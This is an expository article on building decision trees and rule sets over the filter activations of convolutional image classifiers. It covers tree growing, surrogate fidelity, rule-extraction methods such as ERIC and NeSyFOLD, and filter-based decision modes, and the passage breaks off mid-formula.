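# Decision trees over learned concepts in convolutional image classifiers

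## Decision trees, convolutional filters and what a node can test

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "gull", "sparrow" or "fire engine". For most of the 2010s the standard kind was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned pattern detectors over the image, layer after layer. Transformers, a newer design, have since replaced CNNs in part of the field. CNNs classify well, but nobody can tell from their millions of learned numerical weights why a particular photograph was classified as "gull". A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests that a person can follow one by one, but a tree alone classifies photographs badly.

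Researchers have tried to combine decision trees with neural networks since about 1990, according to a survey of these "neural trees" by Li, Song and colleagues (2022). TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s, had a trained network label a set of examples and then grew a tree that reproduced those labels from the same inputs. This suited tables with a modest number of columns. An image has thousands of pixels, and a tree that splits on pixels explains very little. Several methods, most of them published between 2018 and 2021, therefore grow the tree over something the network has learned, which may be a filter's response, an image patch, a group of classes or a named concept.

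### From pixels to logits

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. The first layer of a CNN passes a few dozen filters over that grid. A filter is a small block of learned weights, often three pixels by three. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Most networks then set negative sums to zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, and its activations at all positions form a grid called its feature map.

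The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps, so it responds to arrangements of the simpler patterns below. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two square. Filters in low layers usually respond to textures, while those near the top more often respond to parts of objects. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the filters of the top convolutional layer to represent object parts.

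At the end of the stack the network turns its last feature maps into a single list of numbers, the feature vector. Some networks lay the maps end to end. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, worked with VGG16, a well-known CNN design, on images of 64 by 64 pixels; its last convolutional layer has 512 filters with maps of four by four positions, which makes 8,192 activations. Other networks average each map, so that every filter contributes one number. In the simplest case a final layer then computes a raw score, or logit, for each class $k$ from the feature vector $v$:

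$$s_k = w_k \cdot v + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights for the class and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax function, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. VGG16 has further layers between the feature vector and the logits, but it can be divided in the same way. Hada and colleagues write this division as $y = g(F(x))$, where $F$ extracts features from the image $x$ and $g$ classifies them. They add that the definition is operational, because training does not treat the halves separately and the border is hard to locate in some designs. Still, nearly every tree in this field is built at that border.

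### Growing and reading a tree

A decision tree has internal nodes, each with a test, and leaves, each with a class or a probability for every class. An image starts at the root, and the result of each test determines which child node it goes to next. *ReasonX* (2026), a work on reasoning over such trees, describes a path as a conjunction of conditions. If an image meets every condition on a path to a gull leaf, the tree classifies it as a gull, and those conditions together are the explanation for the classification.

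The classic algorithm for growing a tree is greedy. It tries many candidate tests at the root, keeps the one that separates the classes best, splits the training images with it and repeats this in each child. One common measure of separation is information gain, the drop in entropy, where the entropy of a set of images is $-\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$ and $q_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the set. For example, a set of 50 gulls and 50 sparrows has an entropy of 1 bit. A test that puts 40 gulls and 10 sparrows on one side, and 10 gulls and 40 sparrows on the other, leaves 0.72 bits in each half, a gain of 0.28. *ConceptTree* (2026), a system for robotic manipulation, still grows its tree this way, with a cap on the depth. Li and colleagues point out that nodes low in a greedily grown tree receive only a small fraction of the training data and so tend to overfit.

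The simplest test, an axis-aligned split, compares one feature with a threshold, $x_j > b$. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, $w \cdot x > b$. An axis-aligned node is easy to understand, but a tree may need a very large number of them to approximate a diagonal boundary. On 16 ImageNet classes, the VGG16 network used by Hada and colleagues misclassified 6.79% of test images. CART, a standard algorithm for axis-aligned trees, used 8,192 of the network's activations to build a tree with 1,381 nodes and a depth of 54, which misclassified 21.2%. An oblique tree over the same activations had 39 nodes and misclassified 7.90%. However, each of its nodes tests a weighted sum that may include many activations, so a single node can be harder to understand.

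The other choice is between hard and soft routing. With hard routing, an image follows one branch at each node. With soft routing, it goes down every branch with a probability, and the probability of reaching a leaf $\ell$ is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, $\pi_\ell = \prod_{e \in \text{path}(\ell)} p_e$. Suppose the root gives 0.55 to the left and 0.45 to the right, the left node divides its share 0.6 to 0.4, and the right node divides its share 0.95 to 0.05. Hard routing goes left twice and ends at a leaf with path probability 0.33, although the most probable leaf is on the right, with 0.43. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show that a hard tree cannot recover from an early mistake, while a soft tree can if the early decision was close.

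Soft trees differ in how they use the path probabilities. Wan and colleagues pick the single most probable leaf. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, add up the class probabilities of all leaves, each weighted by its path probability. Soft routing also helps with training, because a hard threshold provides no useful gradient for gradient descent, the usual method of training networks. Many designers therefore train a soft tree and harden it afterwards. According to Li and colleagues, the conversion usually reduces accuracy somewhat. It also shortens the explanation, because the reader has to follow only the nodes on one path instead of every node in the tree.

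### The trouble with pixels

A decision tree might test at its root whether the pixel in row 40, column 112 is brighter than some value. In one photograph that pixel lies on a gull's back, but if the camera shifts slightly, it lies on the sea. The threshold therefore has no stable meaning, and the tree can only compensate by growing separate branches for different positions, sizes and lightings of the same bird. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) reports that, as a result, a single image category has many different decision paths, and listing the path does little to explain the output. It instead colours the pixels on the path red, which shows where the tests fell but gives no reason for them.

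Even on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a tree over raw pixels is larger and less accurate than one over learned features. MNIST is about as favourable to pixels as images get, since each digit sits in the middle of its frame. Hada and colleagues cite an oblique tree over raw pixels with 75 nodes and a test error of 5.69%. Their own tree over the features of LeNet5, a small CNN, had 27 nodes and an error of 1.67%, while LeNet5 itself had an error of 0.61%. One advantage of the pixel tree is that its node weights form visible strokes, such as those that separate a 4 from a 9.

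A CNN's features are less sensitive to movement because the network applies the same filter everywhere. If the gull moves, the peak in the feature map moves with it, and the average or maximum over the map stays roughly the same. (A test on a single one of VGG16's 8,192 activations still depends on position, but only on a four-by-four grid.) But the features no longer show visible strokes. Each is a number with an index, and Hada and colleagues concede that the research community has no systematic understanding of which concepts such features encode. Every method below has to give that number a meaning a person can use.

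### What a node can test instead

The most direct option is for a node to test the activations themselves, as Hada and colleagues do. Nauta and colleagues give each node a prototype, a learned vector that the model compares with every patch of the feature maps and that users see as a patch of a training photograph. Wan and colleagues build a tree of classes in which each inner node represents a group of classes and tests which subgroup's average weights best fit the feature vector. Another option is to fix a vocabulary beforehand, train a model to score each word on an image, and fit a tree to the scores. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) is an early example.

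| What the node tests | Example | The test at one node |
|---|---|---|
| Filter activations | Hada and colleagues | Is a weighted sum of activations above zero? |
| Image patches | Nauta and colleagues | How close does any patch of the image come to the prototype? |
| Groups of classes | Wan and colleagues | Which child's group of classes fits the feature vector best? |
| Concepts named in advance | *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* | Does the score for a named concept pass a threshold? |

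A model can combine properties from different rows. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), for example, the leaves are classes, and each inner node holds a set of named concepts with learned weights that determine the branch.

The tree of Zhang and colleagues has no row in the table because its nodes do not test features. After the CNN makes a prediction, the tree places the image among others for which the network relied on similar filters in similar proportions, to show which filters contributed to the score and how much. Nodes near the root cover reasons that many images share, and each leaf belongs to one image. Zhang and Zhu (2018) state in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* that this tree "is not designed for classification". It therefore fits poorly with the usual definition of a decision tree, given in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), in which branches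 represent decision criteria and leaves represent outcomes.

### Whose prediction it is, and when the name arrives

A surrogate tree is fitted to imitate a trained network. The network still classifies the images, and the tree is used to explain its predictions. A built-in tree is part of the classifier and produces the predictions itself, as in the prototype tree of Nauta and colleagues. The tree of Hada and colleagues is a surrogate for half a network, since it imitates $g$ and takes $F$ as given. Wan and colleagues replace the final layer with a tree, so their tree is built-in, but the layers below it are still an ordinary CNN.

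The difference matters because a surrogate can match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of programs that predict whether a person will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race explicitly. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, an explanation model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, yet completely misdescribe the computation. Hada and colleagues accept that studying a mimic means interpreting the mimic, so they test what the tree suggests on the original network by switching features off. This supports their interpretation better than a high rate of agreement would, though a built-in tree does not need such a test.

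The trees also differ in how their nodes are named. In some, a node is named only after it is built. Wan and colleagues use an algorithm to cluster the classes, then look up each cluster in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. A node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal", their nearest shared ancestor, although the network is trained without any reference to mammals. The lookup fails when the trait the classes share is not a noun in the hierarchy, as with pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical. Nauta and colleagues show an image patch instead of a name and leave the naming to the viewer.

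Other trees test concepts that were named before they were measured. *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability* (2024) detects objects such as posters, flags and candles in photographs, then uses a tree or another simple classifier to decide from those objects whether the picture shows a protest. A concept bottleneck follows the same order inside a neural network. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one model that predicts labels for named concepts and another that predicts the class from these labels alone. Naming concepts first makes it possible to check each detector against labelled images, though its score may still reflect more than the named concept, or something different. Names attached afterwards may be guesses at what the score measures.

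### Accuracy, fidelity and the label on the node

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes accuracy from fidelity. Accuracy is how often a model gives the correct class on images it has not seen. Fidelity is how often a simplified model gives the same output as the model it approximates, whether or not that output is correct. Neither measure shows whether the label on a node is true.

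An invented case makes this concrete. A network classifies 100 photographs of birds and gets 90 right. A surrogate tree gives the same class as the network on 95 of them, a fidelity of 95%. Its accuracy could then lie anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the five disagreements spoil correct answers or repair wrong ones. Those five might also all fall in one leaf that receives ten images, and there the explanation would be no better than a coin toss. (For this reason *ReasonX* attaches a fidelity to each leaf.)

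One node in this tree is labeled "wing", but its filter responds to plain blue sky. Someone chose the label because the photographs with the strongest response all showed spread wings, and the birds were all in flight, so sky surrounded them. The filter barely activates for a gull stretching its wings on a beach and activates strongly for a toy kite in the sky. Renaming the node "sky" would not change the tree's accuracy or fidelity, because the label plays no part in the computation. To catch the error, someone has to paint out the sky and the wings separately and see which change affects the activation.

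Real networks make this sort of substitution. Zhang and Zhu describe a CNN that had learned to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces. When people masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score barely changed, because the network was relying on other parts of the face, such as the eyes. Building the tree into the network doesn't prevent this. Fidelity is no longer a concern, because there is no second model for the tree to match, but the tree's "wing" node can still respond to sky.

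## Trees that split on filter activations

The simplest way to combine a tree with a CNN leaves the network unchanged. It requires a trained classifier, its training images and an ordinary tree-growing program. The tree is a surrogate for the layers above the last convolutional layer.

### Building the tree

The first step is to run every training image through the network and record the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. In VGG16 this layer has 512 filters, so each image produces 512 small grids of activations. The second step pools each grid into one number, such as its maximum, average or norm (a measure of the overall size of its entries). This gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter. A node can then test a filter's response regardless of where in the image it occurred. Some methods also binarise the table by choosing a threshold for each filter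 and replacing each number with 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Another column holds the class that the tree has to predict. In a surrogate, this is normally the network's own prediction, even when it is wrong. Hada and colleagues use the true classes instead, but their networks make almost no mistakes on the training images, so the two columns are nearly identical. The network's predictions are also easy to obtain. According to Li and colleagues, TREPAN used the network to label artificial examples when there were too few real ones, so that it had enough data to choose each test.

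A tree-growing algorithm then searches the table for the filter and threshold that best separate the predicted classes. Suppose the table holds eight photographs, four of which the network classifies as cats and four as dogs, and only two filters:

| Photograph | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Cat 2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Cat 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Cat 4 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Dog 1 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
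| Dog 2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Dog 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Dog 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With four images of each class, the entropy at the root is 1 bit. The best threshold for filter A is 1.8, which puts 3 cats and 1 dog on one side and 1 cat and 3 dogs on the other. Each side has an entropy of 0.811, so the information gain is 0.189. The best threshold for filter B is 2.8, which puts 4 cats and 1 dog on the strong side (entropy 0.722) and 3 dogs on the weak side (entropy 0). The remaining entropy, weighted by the number of images, is 5/8 × 0.722 = 0.451, so the gain is 0.549. The tree therefore splits on filter B at the root.

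The three dogs on the weak side form a leaf. On the strong side, the algorithm repeats the search with the remaining five images and chooses filter A, again at 1.8, which separates cats 1, 2 and 3 from cat 4 and dog 1. Another test on filter A, at 0.85, separates those two. The finished tree classifies all eight photographs as the network does, but one of its paths is the rule "a dog if filter B is above 2.8 and filter A is between 0.85 and 1.8". The algorithm added that rule to fit a single dog, and the rule would probably fail on new photographs.

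Real trees have many such nodes. Jia, Lin and colleagues show one in *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, from a tree fitted to a network with ten classes. The node tests whether the activation of neuron 28 is at most 46.5589. Seventy-one images reach it, of which 35 belong to one class, 24 to another and the rest to five others. To make such trees readable, they built CNN2DT, a visual tool that draws the tree as a flow of images from node to node and shows how the data are distributed at each node. It also attaches words to the filters by comparing where they respond with labelled regions of images.

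Their example is VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They report an accuracy of 89.5%, presumably the network's, and a fidelity of 75%. If so, the tree's accuracy could be anywhere between 64.5% and 85.5%. More importantly, for one image in four the path shown on the screen leads to a class that the network did not predict, which a better display cannot fix.

### Small trees with wider tests

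A larger tree might raise the fidelity, but Good, Kovach and colleagues point out in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* that deep axis-aligned trees lose the interpretability that people value them for. The problem could be the greedy algorithm or the restriction to one feature per node.

An experiment by Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, helps separate the two. They trained LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of small grey images of clothing, shoes and bags, and fitted trees to the 400 activations of the network's last convolutional layer. CART, the greedy algorithm, produced 5,567 nodes and misclassified 23.4% of the test images. A stronger algorithm, still limited to one activation per node, needed 4,400 nodes and misclassified 21.8%. When the same algorithm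 could use a weighted sum of activations at each node, its tree had 12 leaves and an error of 11.7%, about one percentage point worse than the network. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from testing one activation at a time.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali's *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* introduced the stronger algorithm, tree alternating optimization (TAO), which Hada and colleagues also use. A greedy algorithm fixes the root before the lower nodes exist and never revises it. TAO starts with a complete tree of a chosen depth, with random weights at the nodes, and improves it in repeated passes. It updates a node while keeping all the others fixed. For every image that reaches the node, it works out which child would currently lead to the better prediction and labels the image "left" or "right". It then fits a linear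 classifier to those labels. Each leaf predicts the majority class of the images that reach it. Since nodes at the same depth receive different images, the algorithm can update them independently.

The quantity that TAO reduces has two parts:

$$\sum_n L(y_n, T(z_n)) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert_1$$

The first part measures the errors of the tree $T$ on the feature vectors $z_n$, whose correct outputs are $y_n$. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights at all nodes. This penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. If every weight at a node is zero, the node sends all images the same way and the algorithm can delete it.

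Raising $\lambda$ therefore shrinks both the tree and the tests inside it. On the 16 ImageNet classes, Hada and colleagues' most accurate tree had 51 nodes, used 4,423 of VGG16's 8,192 activations and misclassified 7.62% of test images. The 39-node tree they chose as their mimic was nearly as accurate and used 1,366 activations. A still sparser tree, with 31 nodes and one leaf for each class, used only 408 activations and misclassified 9.56%. Their confusion matrix for the 39-node tree and the network, which counts how often each class predicted by one model coincides with each class predicted by the other, is almost perfectly diagonal.

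The sparsest tree is also the easiest to interpret, and it groups the classes largely by background. The container ship and the speedboat share a subtree with the killer whale, the bald eagle and the coral reef. The goldfish is far from all of them because the training photographs show it in bowls. Hada and colleagues infer that the network might badly misclassify an eagle standing on a road. A few photographs could test this hypothesis, which makes it more useful than most lists of activations.

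The penalty also let Hada and colleagues test whether it makes sense to split on individual activations. They multiplied the feature vector by an orthogonal matrix, which mixes every activation with the others but loses no information. A tree without the penalty reached the same error as before, because a weighted sum can undo the mixing, but the error of a sparse tree rose to 11.3%. In VGG16, then, the information about a class is concentrated in small groups of activations. A small tree over the filters could not have worked if the network had spread that information evenly.

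### Switching features off

A sparse tree lists the activations that matter at each node, and Hada and colleagues used these lists to change the network's predictions. Their method relies on two properties: the activations are never negative, because the network sets negative sums to zero, and the constants in the node tests are practically zero. A node then sends an image right if the weighted sum of activations is positive and left if it is negative.

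Suppose a node gives feature 1 a weight of 0.8 and feature 2 a weight of −0.5. An image with values of 2 and 1 scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and goes right. If someone sets feature 1 to zero, the score becomes −0.5 and the image goes left. So does any other image, because no positive term is left. If feature 2 is also zero, the score is exactly zero, on the border between left and right, so the method can add a small positive amount to feature 2. Repeating this at every node on the path to the husky leaf yields a mask that sends all images there. Masking only at the parents of the husky leaves keeps all images out of those leaves.

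The masks work on the tree by construction, so Hada and colleagues tested them on the network itself by passing the masked activations to the original upper layers of VGG16, which were not used to build the tree. A mask needed to change about 200 of VGG16's 8,192 activations, or about 40 of LeNet5's 800. Masks meant to send every image to one chosen class succeeded for all 16 classes. Masks meant to suppress a single class generally worked, though better for some classes than for others. A third kind turned one class into the class on the neighbouring leaf, but a small share of the images ended up in some other class. When the researchers instead erased every activation that the tree does not use, 83% of the total, VGG16 classified as well as before.

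Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Classifying every photograph as "husky" means erasing the support for all the alternatives along the way, and an intervention that crude could succeed even if the tree were wrong in its details. Suppressing one class while leaving the other 15 alone is a harder test, and the tree did well on it but not perfectly. The masks don't show what in the image the activations respond to.

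Each activation in a convolutional layer depends on a limited region of the image. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán drew these regions on the image, weighted by their importance at a node. The node that separates bags from sneakers uses 32 of the 400 activations, and their regions are concentrated in the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe leaves empty space. One oddly shaped bag lacked that corner, and both the tree and the network classified it as a shoe. When the researchers drew the corner in, both classified it correctly. The node that separates coats from shirts needs 193 activations, and a reader learns little from it except that coats and shirts look alike.

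### Rules over binarised filters

Another family of methods keeps the one-filter tests and simplifies the values instead. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) call a filter active on an image if the norm of its feature map exceeds the filter's average norm over the training images. They then grow a tree of limited depth over these yes-or-no values to predict the network's output, and rewrite each path as a rule whose conditions can be positive or negative. They named the filters by looking at the images that activate each one most, and one of the resulting rules is "if there is a crowd and no grass, the scene is a street".

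That rule is absurd in general, but the network was trained only on images of streets, forest roads and desert roads, and among these, people are good evidence of a street. The rule also explains why both the network and the rules misclassified one photograph of a forest road with people and no grass as a street.

Townsend and colleagues used VGG16 and photographs of five kinds of road scene from Places365, a large collection of scenes, and extracted rules for every combination of three kinds. On the best combination, described above, the network classified 94.7% of test images correctly and the rules 90.3%. The program had 25 rules with 127 conditions, using 33 of the 512 filters. When driveways replaced desert roads, the network still reached 90.9%, but the 33 extracted rules reached only 69.6%. A short program can therefore imitate the network well or poorly. Adding rules that derived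 the activity of filters in higher layers from those in lower layers reduced accuracy further and made the program grow exponentially.

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) changes two parts of this recipe. It sets a filter's threshold at 0.6 times the filter's average norm plus 0.7 times the norm's standard deviation. For filter B in the table of cats and dogs, this gives 3.54, against an average of 3.58. It also replaces the tree with an ordered list of rules with exceptions, such as "a bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless exception 1 applies". The learning algorithm first finds conditions that cover many images of a class, then learns exceptions for the images those conditions cover wrongly. The rule list can also replace the upper layers of the network and make the predictions, which turns the surrogate into a built-in model.

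Padalkar and colleagues compared their rules with ERIC's on VGG16 networks with 2 to 43 classes. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, a training method that makes each class depend on a few strongly active filters, and extracted rules again. Each cell in the last three columns gives fidelity, accuracy and the total number of conditions in the rules.

| Images | Classes | Accuracy of the network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
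|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 2 | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 93%, 92%, 28 | 93%, 92%, 12 |
| Rooms | 3 | 94% | 82%, 81%, 118 | 85%, 84%, 49 | 87%, 86%, 16 |
| Rooms | 5 | 85% | 65%, 63%, 171 | 67%, 64%, 131 | 70%, 67%, 30 |
| Rooms | 10 | 70% | 39%, 36%, 208 | 46%, 42%, 131 | 49%, 44%, 65 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are shorter than ERIC's in every row. The gains in fidelity are small, and they are less certain because ERIC's code is proprietary and Padalkar and colleagues had to use the figures its developers had published. Their networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, whereas Townsend and colleagues had trained theirs from scratch in 2020.

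The bigger problem is that NeSyFOLD's fidelity falls from 93% to 46% as the number of rooms rises from two to ten. With ten rooms, the rules disagree with the network more often than they agree, so a reader who follows a rule to "waiting room" has probably not learned why the network chose its answer. The network itself was weak on ten rooms, and Padalkar and colleagues learned those rules only from the 10% of images on which it was most confident.

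The number of classes cannot be the whole cause, since fidelity was much higher for 43 classes of traffic sign than for ten classes of room. Signs have clear edges and are designed to look different from one another, while a home office and an ordinary office contain much the same furniture. But even for signs, the rules were 23 points less accurate than the network, despite using 418 conditions.

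Part of this loss comes from binarising, as the eight photographs show. With the average as threshold, filters A and B divide the animals the same way the tree's first tests did. But cat 4 and dog 1 now have the same values, 0 for A and 1 for B, so no tree or rule over these two columns can separate them. With the original numbers, a tree could test the same filter again at a second threshold, but a binarised filter can contribute only once to a path. Binarising does at least prevent the contrived rule about filter A lying between 0.85 and 1.8. The loss grows with the number of classes, which Padalkar and colleagues attribute to each filter being shared by more classes.

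Elite BackProp eases the problem by giving each class a few filters of its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that presents NeSyFOLD as a way to extract rules from CNNs, reports that Elite BackProp often reduces rule size by more than 60% with no loss of accuracy.

The reductions in the table, between 50% and 77%, broadly agree with the survey. However, the rules describe the retrained network, so someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use would have to replace it with the retrained one first.

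Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) extend this approach in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. They add a term to the training objective that pushes the filters' outputs towards two values, so that binarising them after training loses less information. They report rule sets that are on average 53% smaller and 9% more accurate than those of earlier methods, with accuracy within 3% of the original network's. This method also requires training the network differently, so the same caveat applies.

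### Filters that can replace one another

Suppose the cat-and-dog network has a third filter, C, which responds strongly to all four cats and to dog 2. Its information gain is 0.549, the same as filter B's, so the algorithm has to break the tie arbitrarily. If dog 1 is missing from the training sample, filter B separates the remaining animals perfectly and becomes the root. If dog 2 is missing instead, filter C becomes the root. A single missing photograph can therefore determine the root, which affects every test below it.

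This makes it risky to conclude anything from a filter's absence from a tree. Once the tree splits on B at the root, splitting on C adds little, so C may never appear even though the network may rely on both. The penalty in TAO has a similar effect, because it tends to keep one of several interchangeable activations and remove the rest. Ranking features by the usual importance scores does not solve this either. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (2023) reports that selecting features by these scores hurts a tree model's performance when the features are correlated.

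Hada and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features could lead to very different trees, and even different masks, for the same network. When they started TAO from five random trees, the results were very similar. They did not examine what happens if the network itself is retrained, which could change every filter. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán got more varied trees by changing the strength and distribution of the penalty. Three trees for the same LeNet-5 had test errors between 11.7% and 13.0%, but their roots used 122, 253 and 341 activations. All three imitate the network reasonably well, and their accuracy doesn't identify one of them as the explanation.

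The masking experiments partly avoid this difficulty. If a mask changes the network's predictions as intended, the activations in it matter, whether or not another tree would have chosen different ones. But the experiments cannot show that the activations outside the mask have no effect on classification. Erasing the 83% of VGG16's activations that the tree did not use showed that the remaining ones are enough to classify the images, but showing that they are necessary would require erasing them and keeping the others.

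A more direct remedy is to merge similar filters before building anything on them. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes NeSyFOLD-G, a version of NeSyFOLD that groups filters whose feature maps have high cosine similarity and treats each group as a unit in the rules. In the example, B and C would probably form one group, so there would be no choice to make between them. The rule would also more accurately reflect what the network uses, but its condition would refer to several filters and may be harder to name.

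## Trees that group images by the filters behind each prediction

A tree that splits on filters has to choose between filters that respond alike, and the filter it doesn't choose can disappear from the explanation. Zhang and colleagues' tree avoids this choice by grouping images instead of splitting on filters. For every training photograph of a bird, for example, the method calculates how strongly the CNN's bird score depends on each filter in the top convolutional layer, then groups photographs with similar dependences. One node might contain standing birds, for which the network relies on filters for the head, and another might contain flying birds, for which it relies on filters for the wings.

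### Making each filter respond to one part

If a filter responds to several things, knowing that the network relies on it is not very informative. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) note in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* that a filter in a high layer of an ordinary CNN may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. They add a filter loss to the training objective. This loss pushes each filter towards a single object part without part labels. The tree method retrains its network with this loss before building the tree.

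The loss compares a filter's feature map with a set of templates. For a map of $n$ by $n$ positions there are $n^2$ positive templates, one for each place where the part could appear, and one negative template for images that do not contain it. The positive template for a part at row $r$ and column $c$ has this value at row $i$ and column $j$:

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - 4\,\frac{|i-r| + |j-c|}{n},\; -1\right)$$

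Here $\tau$ is a small positive constant. On a map of 14 by 14 positions, the template equals $\tau$ at its centre, turns negative four steps away and reaches $-\tau$ at seven steps. The negative template is $-\tau$ everywhere. To measure how well a feature map $x$ fits a template $T$, the method multiplies the two position by position, sums the products, exponentiates the sum and divides by a normalising constant. A map with one sharp peak fits the template centred on that peak, but a map with two distant peaks fits no template well because one of the peaks always falls where the template is negative.

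The loss is the negative mutual information between feature maps and templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T) \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Mutual information is high when a feature map clearly matches one template. Zhang and colleagues show that reducing the loss, which increases mutual information, reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and where the part is in the image. The filter's category is the one whose images activate it most. A bird filter should therefore activate in one place on a bird and not activate on cats.

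The requirement that each filter respond to a single place is based on the assumption that a pattern that repeats across an object is a texture, while a part occurs once. Although a cat has two eyes, Zhang and colleagues expect a separate filter to learn each one, because the areas around the eyes are mirror images and not identical.

The altered network also contains a mask, which multiplies the filter's feature map for each image by the positive template centred on the strongest activation and sets negative results to zero. This removes activations far from the peak whether or not the loss has changed what the filter responds to, so a picture of a masked feature map will look as though the filter responded to only one part.

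Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of the mask from that of the loss in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, and found that the loss does concentrate the filters. They used VGG-16 networks and photographs of six kinds of animal from VOC Part, a collection with outlined body parts. Measured before masking, 37% of the filters' activation lay close to the peak in networks with the mask alone, compared with 57% in networks with both the mask and the loss.

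They also measured how much the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head varies from photograph to photograph. A lower value means that the filter follows the same part more consistently. In the top layer, which the tree uses, the value was 0.139 for an ordinary VGG-16, 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with the mask and the loss, so the loss had no visible benefit on this measure. In the layer below, the loss lowered the value slightly, from 0.134 with the mask alone to 0.126.

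### Writing the score as a weighted sum

Above its convolutional layers, VGG-16 has layers that compute weighted sums and set the negative ones to zero, a step known as ReLU. For any single image, some of these sums are positive and the rest are zero. Once that pattern is fixed, only weighted sums of weighted sums remain, and they collapse into one:

$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)}\, x^{(h,w,d)} + b$$

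Here $y$ is the logit of the category, $x^{(h,w,d)}$ is the activation of filter $d$ at row $h$ and column $w$, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $g^{(h,w,d)}$ is the gradient, the rate at which $y$ changes with that activation. Each activation's contribution to $y$ is its value times its gradient.

The weights differ between images because different images make different sums positive. Suppose a network has only a head filter $x_1$ and a wing filter $x_2$, and its upper layers compute $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. A standing bird with activations (2, 1) makes the last term zero, so $y = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and the gradient is (1, 1). A flying bird with activations (1, 2) makes both terms positive, so $y = 2x_2 - 1$ and the gradient is (0, 2). The head filter also responds to the flying bird, but its effects on the two terms cancel, so its contribution is zero.

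Zhang and colleagues then reduce each feature map to one number. For each filter they add up the activations over all positions and average the gradient over all positions, with a scaling factor that evens out differences between strong and weak filters. This gives two short vectors, with one entry per filter, and an approximate score:

$$y \approx \mathbf{g}^T \mathbf{x} + b$$

They justify averaging the gradient over the whole map on the grounds that the filter's activation has a single peak. But if all the activation sits at one position, only the gradient at that position matters, so the average is a close approximation only if the gradient changes little from position to position. They also rescale $\mathbf{g}$ to length one, and $y$ and $b$ by the same factor, so that $\mathbf{g}$ records how much the network relies on each filter relative to the others.

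### From one leaf per image to a few modes

CART starts at the root and splits the training images, while this tree starts at the leaves. Each training photograph of the category gets its own leaf, which holds that photograph's $\mathbf{g}$, and all the leaves hang directly from the root. The algorithm then picks two of the root's children, puts a new node above them and repeats. Every new node holds a decision mode, a pattern of filter weights that stands for all the photographs below it:

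$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\alpha} \circ \bar{\mathbf{g}}$$

The vector $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ has length one and points in the direction with the highest total cosine similarity to the photographs' gradients. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Since the gradients all have length one, $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is simply their sum, rescaled. The vector $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which filters the node keeps, and the symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The method chooses $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

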